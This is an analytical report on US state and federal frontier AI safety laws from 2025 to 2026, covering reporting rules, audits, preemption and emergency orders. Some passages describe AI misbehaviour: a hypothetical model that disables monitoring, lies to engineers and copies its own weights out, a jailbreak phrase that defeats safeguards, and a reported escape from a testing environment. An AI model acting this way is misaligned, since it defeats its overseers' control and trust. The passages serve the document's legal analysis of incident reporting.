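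Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the RAISE Act. She often used chapter amendments, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, and she signed the bill in December after agreeing on one with the legislature. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

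The amendment that followed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article that the June bill created and replaces it with a new one. Much of the new wording comes from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

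| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Chapter amendment, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases | Banned | No ban |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Small copies of large models | Covered if they cost over $5 million in computing | Covered only if they pass 10²⁶ operations |
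| Incidents | Critical harm, or listed events that show an increased risk of it | California's definition |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| State access to the safety plan | Everything, except what federal law protects | No stated right to see what the company redacts |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
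| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who administers it | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general seeks the fines |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Developers make the "small copies" by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation can reproduce much of a large model's ability for far less money, so a threshold based on computing power alone is likely to miss some capable models.

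The largest change is the loss of the release ban. Under the June text, if a developer released a model that its own tests showed to pose an unreasonable risk, the attorney general could have sought an injunction and a fine of up to $10 million. Under the amended act, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. The release breaks the law only if the developer's own framework rules it out, and each developer can choose whether to include such a rule.

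Hochul's complaint about specificity explains some of the rewrite. The June definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Developers might have argued for years about what that meant, even though the event counted only if it also gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. But the complaint doesn't explain the lower fines, since a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million fine. A better explanation is that Hochul wanted to match California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the lower fines bring New York closer to SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation.

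If New York aimed to match California's law, it also adopted the terms that had been negotiated there. Companies that took part in the discussions over SB 53 had less need to win the same points again in New York.

The new office, by contrast, can make rules, receives incident reports, and collects its costs from large developers. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a current statement of their ownership and contacts and paid their share of the costs. This requirement resembles a license, but the office cannot bar a company from operating because its model is dangerous. The office must also publish a yearly report and recommend changes to the law. In these respects it resembles the Frontier Model Division that California legislators cut from SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents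 the office, the 72-hour deadline and a duty to describe safety plans "in detail" as improvements on California's law.

Colorado's legislature also changed an AI law after its enactment. The state's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed the act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but left the duties unchanged. The delay gave opponents the whole 2026 regular session to seek changes to those duties before any company had to comply.

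### A stolen model and no injuries

A hypothetical incident shows how the definitions differ. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its tests show that, without safeguards, the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. On Monday an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the weights. On Thursday the company traces the copy to a rented server and persuades the server's owner to delete it. Nobody has been hurt, but the company can't tell whether the intruder made other copies.

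| Version | Must the company report the theft? | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 | Yes | 15 days, attorney general |
| SB 53, final | No | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes | 72 hours, attorney general and homeland security division |
| RAISE Act, amended | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315, first AI text and final | No | None |

The theft falls outside the three laws because they count unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule for emergencies doesn't help, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and on a literal reading the theft is not a critical safety incident. The company could report the theft voluntarily. If it did not, and the intruder had kept a copy of the weights that later helped someone release a virus, the company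 would have to report the theft only after people fell ill.

Alexandra Tsalidis, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the San Francisco Public Press that a theft of weights should be a "huge red flag" because the injuries come later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. The narrower rule is easier to apply, because companies can easily tell whether someone has been injured, while the June RAISE text would have required them to judge within days whether a theft was evidence of an increased risk. But a state could have kept the rule simple by requiring companies to report every theft of a frontier model's weights.

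Now suppose the model is the threat. While doing routine work for the company's engineers, it switches off a monitoring program, gives them a false account of what it did, and starts copying its own weights to an outside server before an engineer stops it. All three laws would probably require the company to report this near miss even if no one was hurt, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Their definitions of a reportable incident include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislatures therefore kept near-miss reporting for deceptive models, although they dropped it for attempted theft by people.

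An employee might still tell the state about the stolen weights. California and Illinois protect employees who work on critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Neither state's protection would cover an outside security consultant who discovered the theft. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

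The injury requirement entered SB 53 on September 5, 2025, a week before the Assembly's final vote, and no one involved has publicly explained it. Three states' laws now contain the same words.

### Illinois: from a loan law to an AI law

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025), as filed in January 2025, made a technical change to the title section of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, so comparing its introduced and final texts does not show how its AI provisions changed. Illinois legislators often file such placeholders and fill them in later. This one had already passed a committee and a second reading when Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, took it over in May 2026.

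In February, Edly-Allen had filed a bill with the same name as the eventual law. The official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and a public computing cluster, but no audits. The bill, which is unrelated to the federal S. 3312, never left the state Senate. On May 11 she filed a new text as an amendment to SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) follows California's law closely but adds a yearly independent audit. It is the earliest version of SB 315 that concerns AI, so the table compares it with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that the Senate passed ten days later and the House left unchanged.

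| Subject | May 11 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Who may audit | Any third party | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety |
| Independence | No detailed rule | No financial interest in either direction, and no payment that depends on the result |
| What the auditor sees | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules the company may set |
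| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Whether the company "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| What the state sees | The audit report, with redactions only where federal law requires them | The report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety |
| What the public sees | A redacted report | A redacted report and a summary, within 30 days |
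| Fine for not having an audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Unchanged |

The audit provision survived, since the duty, the companies it binds and the penalty all remain. The rules on auditors became stricter. The May 11 text would have let a company hire an audit firm in which it owned shares.

The final text lets auditors report less than the first one did. If a company changed its framework and published the required justification after 40 days instead of 30, an auditor who noticed would have had to list the delay under the first text, but could treat it as immaterial under the final one. The company may also forbid auditors to take notes or remove documents. These limits are understandable, because a careless auditor could leak secrets that developers are supposed to protect under the law, but they make the auditor's work harder to check.

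The change in what the state can see may matter more. The first text would have let officials read nearly the whole audit report on request. The final text lets the company remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from the state's copy. It gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, though its drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes get one, because it exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests.

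Other amendments widened the bill. Like New York, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay for the law's administration, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. Under the first text, a company could follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's rule on incident reports. The final text allows this for the whole act, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

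### Why the audit duty survived in Illinois

The audit was the most disputed part of the bill. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reported objections from the committee hearings. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. He also complained that Illinois was departing from the framework it was supposed to share with California and New York. Ninia Linero of TechNet said auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. Senate Republican leader John Curran said nothing in the bill's first version would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

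The objection about cost applies poorly to this bill, which requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kudon replied in part that such revenue would become common as the industry grew. Curran's objection was sound, and Edly-Allen could address it without giving up the audit. She amended the bill to specify who could audit, what the report should contain and how companies could protect confidential information. She also delayed the first audits by a year. Schweikert reported that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but did not say who asked for which change.

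The Senate adopted four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill 52 to 5 the same day. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, 16 days after the first AI text appeared, and Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor that day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6 and describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

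Nine months earlier, California's legislature had dropped a milder audit duty that would have started in 2030. Several differences might explain why Illinois went further, including that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for its bill. In 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom to excuse companies that followed federal or European rules. Another Illinois bill would have done much the same. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could have met the bill's safety-protocol duty by accepting the European code or signing a suitable federal agreement. OpenAI told Illinois legislators that it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms.

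By 2026 the companies also had less reason to oppose SB 315. They already had to publish frameworks in California and would soon have to in New York, so most of the bill required little more than they were doing. The audit was the main new cost, and companies with billions in revenue could afford it.

The procedure also differed. California legislators removed the audit requirement through the suspense file, without testimony. In Illinois, critics stated their objections in committee, and the sponsor answered them with amendments that dealt only with that bill. The Illinois process makes it easier to repair a provision than to delete it. The bill's speed may also have helped, since opponents had little more than two weeks to organize.

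One law isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most. But it does show that a legislature can pass outside checks on AI companies, and that the companies don't always oppose them. Trade groups opposed the audit, but two of the companies it will bind supported the bill. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic praised its "enforceable accountability", as quoted in the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

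It is less clear how much the audits will reveal. Auditors will check whether a company has followed the law's section on frameworks and transparency, including the requirement to follow its own framework. They will not judge whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. An auditor should catch a developer that skips a virus test it promised, but would have nothing to report if the developer had never promised one. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that such rules should be "foundational safeguards" and warned that states might come to treat a modest baseline as the long-term norm.

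### What SB 53 has made public so far

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the only one of the three laws to bind developers that year. New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules start the same day, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

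Outsiders can observe compliance with some of SB 53's duties much more easily than with others. Companies must post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, where anyone can compare them. But their publication is weak evidence of the law's effect. Transformer wrote in 2025 that most of the companies already shared such documents, if inconsistently, and New York's legislature states in its amended act that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice. The law's larger change is that a company now risks a fine if it drops or ignores its framework.

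The public learns far less about incidents. Companies report them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law exempts those reports. It also exempts the summaries large developers send the office, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office's first public report on incidents, due on January 1, 2027, will give combined figures without naming companies. The attorney general will publish a similar report on whistleblowers. New York's first incident report is due a year after California's, and Illinois's is due by January 1, 2029.

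A low count in California's report could mean that few dangerous incidents happened, or that companies had incidents like the stolen model and did not have to report them. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must also send the legislature its first recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover, but it does not have to review the definition of an incident.

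## Congress in 2025 and 2026: overriding state laws and new duties for AI developers

Congress could pass a federal law that overrides all three of these state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Some AI companies want this because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In 2025 the leading proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI and set no federal rules to replace state ones. By 2026 the sponsors of preemption were offering federal duties for AI developers in exchange, some stricter than anything the states had enacted. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

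### A ban on state AI laws that shrank and then disappeared

In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill that contained most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the ban's terms changed.

| Stage | Terms |
|---|---|
| Original | States may not regulate AI for ten years |
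| First revision | Only states that hold off on regulating AI can get certain federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure |
| Second revision | Five years instead of ten, with exemptions for some laws, such as those protecting children |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate removes the provision, 99 to 1 |

The Senate was passing the budget bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. That exclusion probably explains why the first revision turned a ban into a condition on federal money.

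The second revision came from Ted Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had co-sponsored the TEST AI Act. One of its exemptions was for a Tennessee law, popular with the country music industry, against using AI to copy a performer's voice without consent. But a state law lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of criticism from the committee's Democrats, quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations, which argued that many of the exempt laws burden AI systems by design because they respond to harms AI created. A company could have argued in court that the Tennessee law placed such a burden because it specifically restricts voice-cloning tools.

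Blackburn soon withdrew her support and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, a margin that understates support for the ban. Cruz voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed, and he said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Still, the opposition was broad and included most Republican governors.

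The ban would have reduced regulation, and some technology leaders welcomed the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Yet the ban narrowed much as AI safety bills do, as its backers gave up parts of it to win votes. A bill's narrowing therefore doesn't show, by itself, that industry weakened it. Narrowing a bill can also fail to win support. The ban's exemptions won over few critics because the burden test cancelled much of their effect.

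Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". The main preemption proposals of 2026 did include some federal provisions in return.

### Voluntary programs from the House Science Committee

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept its work on voluntary standards and testing, but the department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones. Congress had still not established the center in law.

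On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill. The committee approved ten AI bills at that markup, all by unanimous or nearly unanimous votes. The table gives the committee's summaries of three of them.

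| Bill | What it would do | Changes at markup |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | NIST writes voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare data for training AI | Guidelines must align with privacy statutes |
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law | "Conforming and technical" substitute, plus three additions to the center's work |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | NIST runs a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems | "Conforming and technical" substitute |

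All three bills passed the committee 29 to 0, and none puts a duty on an AI company. If the committee's descriptions are accurate, the substitutes made few substantive changes, whereas the substitute for the TEST AI Act had replaced most of that bill. The committee's summary of H.R. 9363 still gives "secure, resilient, and trustworthy" AI as a goal, although the bill's title mentions only security. H.R. 9341 is about the quality and accessibility of data.

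The amendments to H.R. 9363 mostly widened it. By voice vote, the committee added research on explainability and interpretability, standards for AI agents, and the study of AI systems that do AI research on their own. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee had cut research on measuring explainability and interpretability from S. 4178, its bill for the same office.

The center did less well on resources. Obernolte offered amendments to raise its authorized funding to $100 million and to let it hire enough technical experts, then withdrew both. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew one that would have added child safety assessments. Members often withdraw amendments that lack the votes, or in return for a promise of further talks, and the committee's summary doesn't give the reasons for these withdrawals. Withdrawal is another way for a provision to drop out without a recorded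 vote.

H.R. 9333 covers a much wider range of problems than the TEST AI Act of 2024. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) directs NIST to develop a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one, and to classify both "safety-related" and "security-related" flaws. A flaw is any condition or behavior that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security "or other undesirable effects". The policy can be implicit, and a flaw doesn't have to involve malicious intent or actual harm.

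Under that definition, the model that gives low scores to job applicants with career breaks could count as flawed even though nobody had attacked it. An applicant's lawyer or an outside researcher could report it to the database, whether the employer was a federal agency or a clothing store. But the vendor wouldn't have to report the flaw, answer the report or fix the model. For actual incidents, the bill would only have NIST convene experts to consider how companies might report them voluntarily and whether tracking them is worth the cost.

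The wide scope and the lack of duties are probably connected, because a vague definition of "flaw" worries a company less if the company can ignore the whole program.

### The Great American AI Act: what three years of preemption would buy

Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a bill that would bind companies. On June 4, 2026, they published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors release for comment before filing a bill. Two Democrats and two Republicans joined them. A few days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

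For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of another California law, on watermarking AI content. The office expected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", which seems to mean replaced with similar national rules.

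In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models would have had to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days
- let a licensed outside organization check them twice a year

The outside check would have been stronger than the Illinois audit because the verifiers would also have judged whether a company's framework was good enough. If a company had never promised to test whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a verifier could have reported the omission and recommended the test.

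Fines would have been higher too, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A company that failed to publish a framework for 100 days could have owed $100 million. The draft would also have let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules, protected whistleblowers, and authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

The timing made this bargain worse for states. The section on frameworks and incident reports would have expired three years after enactment, but companies would have had a year to publish their first frameworks. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, the framework duty would have applied from January 1, 2028, to January 1, 2030. If preemption had begun on the day of enactment, states would have given up three years of their own rules for two years of the federal duty. During the first year, neither state nor federal law might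 have required a company to publish a framework.

A confidentiality clause might also have weakened enforcement. It barred any government from regulating an activity using information that a company had given the center about it. Another clause directed the center to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general. The draft didn't explain how officials should follow both.

Critics focused on preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

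The rest of the draft had proposals on many subjects, from workforce training to cybersecurity. Several resemble parts of the 2024 Senate bills, including a program for AI testbeds, a part on research security, and certifications for outside fellows, which were the subject of one of Cruz's successful amendments to S. 4178. Their return supports the view that lapsed bills can still supply text for later ones.

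### The FRONTIER Act: a stronger version with fewer companies under full scrutiny

On July 23 the same six sponsors took the frontier safety provisions out of the draft, revised them and introduced them as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The table shows the main differences between the two. Its entries on state laws and on the July bill's overall contents come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

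| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a framework | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Content of frameworks | Regulations may set methods and thresholds | Regulations must set minimum requirements |
| Check on compliance | Licensed verifier, twice a year | Independent auditor, once a year, with no license |
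| Check on whether safeguards are adequate | All developers that need a framework | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | Always an incident | An incident only if it also meets another part of the definition |
| Emergency suspension of a model | No such power | Commerce secretary may order it |
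| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Duration of main duties | Three years | No expiry date |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating model development, for three years | Those on transparency, outside checks and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The bill widened in some respects and narrowed in others. The June draft would not have covered a startup that spends $2 billion on AI over three years and earns $60 million, but the new test would. That startup would need only a yearly compliance audit, however. Only the very largest developers would face the closer review, in which a licensed verifier judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

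The July bill also no longer requires companies to report some safeguard failures. Suppose users discover a phrase that makes a model ignore its instructions not to help with biological weapons, and the company fixes the problem before anyone misuses it. The June draft would have required a report because the model's safeguards had failed. The July bill would require one only if the company had also lost control of the model or another part of the definition applied.

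For theft, however, preemption would replace a weaker reporting rule with a stronger one. Both texts count any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. If an intruder copied a model without causing injury, the July bill would require the company to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, while none of the three state laws would require a report.

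Much of the bill comes from the state laws it would override. Its rules for the yearly audit closely follow those Illinois enacted less than three weeks earlier, including the company's right to restrict note-taking and the instruction to report whether it has "substantially complied". Like New York's law, the bill would forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. It also borrows California's requirement that companies regularly report on the risks of models they use internally. A provision that survives in a state can therefore end up in a federal bill, even one that would stop states from improving on it.

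#### Who would decide that a model is safe enough

The licensed verifiers would accept a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Suppose a model produces benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model would pass. The test sets no maximum for the risk, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who would suffer in the disaster.

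The bill does more to make verifiers independent than to make the test demanding. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. They could lose their license if models they approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless they had flagged the problem and the company had ignored their advice. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. This protection would make it easier for small organizations to become verifiers, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it would also give verifiers less reason to be careful.

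The schedule also has a weakness. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the government first licensed one able to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if the government never licensed any.

The strongest new provision is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model, including its development and internal use, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. To renew a final order, the secretary would need a new finding. A company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

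The bill would also limit the government by barring any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold, only Congress could bring it under the law.

#### Why the bill changed before its introduction

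The sponsors had published the June draft to get comments. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft. The new limits on preemption respond to at least part of the earlier criticism. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The incident may have helped win support for the bill, but it probably came too late to affect the wording, since the printed text dates from July 22.

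Any comparison that starts with the introduced text would miss these changes, because the sponsors had already added the emergency power and dropped whistleblower protection by then. The loss of whistleblower protection might matter less than it seems. The July bill's list of state duties to override doesn't mention whistleblowers either, so California's and Illinois's protections would probably stay in force.

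### Why the approved bills had not reached the House floor

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. It also mentions a measure requiring transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, which matches the FRONTIER Act. That bill seems not to have been among the eleven, because LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed it still waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, with the Science Committee next. The ten bills from the June markup probably made up most of the eleven, and the three described above contain only voluntary programs and tasks for government bodies.

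House leaders have not publicly explained the delay, but opposition to the Science Committee's bills is unlikely to be the main reason. At most one committee member voted against each bill, so most could probably have passed under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House also had time for some AI-related legislation, since it passed a bill about data centers and energy costs on September 16.

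Leaders may have been holding the bills for a larger package. Obernolte and Trahan had included an AI center, a research computing program and model documentation in their June draft, and the Science Committee approved separate bills on the same subjects. If leaders meant to pass these together with preemption, the popular bills would have had to wait for the disputed preemption measure. The delay may also have been ordinary, since the committee finished its markup in late June of an election year, shortly before the August recess.

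The FRONTIER Act had less time because its sponsors filed it just before the recess. It also faced more obstacles, since two committees had to consider it and it included the preemption clause that safety groups had opposed in June. It could have stalled through inaction alone.

### Senate talks on blocking unsafe models

The Senate Commerce Committee spent its August 5 markup mainly on protecting children. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* welcomed new privacy protections for users under 18 but called the meeting a "missed opportunity" because the bills did nothing about discrimination by AI systems. The coalition cited its own poll, in which 75% of respondents said that companies using AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing should have to prove that their systems don't discriminate. An advocacy group's poll is weak evidence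 of how voters would weigh such a rule against its costs. Unlike the bills in the markup, S. 3312, which the Senate was considering in 2023, would have required companies to explain how they managed harmful bias.

By September, Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, now the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about the most advanced models. All three had sponsored or criticized the AI bills of 2024. No text was public, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what Senate aides and others told Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

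Cruz's part in these talks is surprising because in 2024 he had opposed even a voluntary AI Safety Institute. Two years later he was helping to negotiate a power to keep models off the market. He said the talks concerned catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats, which is a far narrower range of harms than the bills he had opposed covered. He was also getting preemption, which he had wanted in 2025. He may have come to value preemption enough to accept this power in exchange, but AI had also become more capable in those two years, and he may simply have changed his mind about the danger.

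The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to test their models with government experts. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers licensed by the government. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a third approach, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) adds that the department would have 90 days to set up the program, which would include classified tests.

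Government testers don't depend on the companies for income, and they can use classified information about weapons. But an agency may struggle to hire enough experts, and if it works slowly, it could delay every new model. Private verifiers could expand faster, but they would have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disputes over how far the bill should go and reported that Cantwell had raised concerns publicly. Gold still thought the bill was the most likely route to AI legislation that year.

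### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would let the government act against an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ in who can stop a model and how quickly.

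If an outside evaluator concluded that a model already on sale posed such a risk, both texts would require the evaluator to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could then issue a provisional order that took effect as soon as the company received it, and the company could contest it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court first, so the model could stay on sale until a judge acted. Requiring court approval would make it harder for an administration to suspend a model for political reasons, but judges would have to rule on a technical question in an emergency.

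The draft also set a weaker requirement for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department instead of needing a license. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. His argument applies less strongly to Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, which don't require auditors to have a license but do require relevant expertise. Nathan Calvin, who had defended the amendments to SB 1047 in 2024 and was now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

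Anthropic told lawmakers that the preemption wording in its draft was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. The draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including laws that Anthropic had supported in California and Illinois.

The leaked draft is better evidence for the capture explanation than anything in the record of the TEST AI Act, because a company wrote its own version of a federal safety law and took it to Congress in private. It doesn't show that Congress adopted the company's wording. The leak may even have reduced the draft's influence, since advocates could then compare it line by line with the FRONTIER Act.

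### What supporters of preemption offered in return

The table puts the proposals in order.

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, original version, 2025 | All AI regulation | Ten years | None |
| Moratorium, last version, 2025 | AI regulation, with exemptions | Five years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed verifiers |
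| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on transparency, outside checks and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No end date | The same, with verifiers only for the largest developers, plus yearly audits and emergency orders |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not public | Not public | Duty of care, power to block models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Not reported | Registered evaluators, court orders to block models |

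Between 2025 and July 2026, supporters of preemption asked to override fewer kinds of state law and offered more federal oversight in return. State laws probably contributed to this change, because companies gain little from preemption if states have no rules. By July 2026, three states had enacted frontier safety laws, one of which included audits, so members of Congress had a reason to bargain and a text to copy. The failure of the moratorium had also shown that the Senate would not override state laws without something in return.

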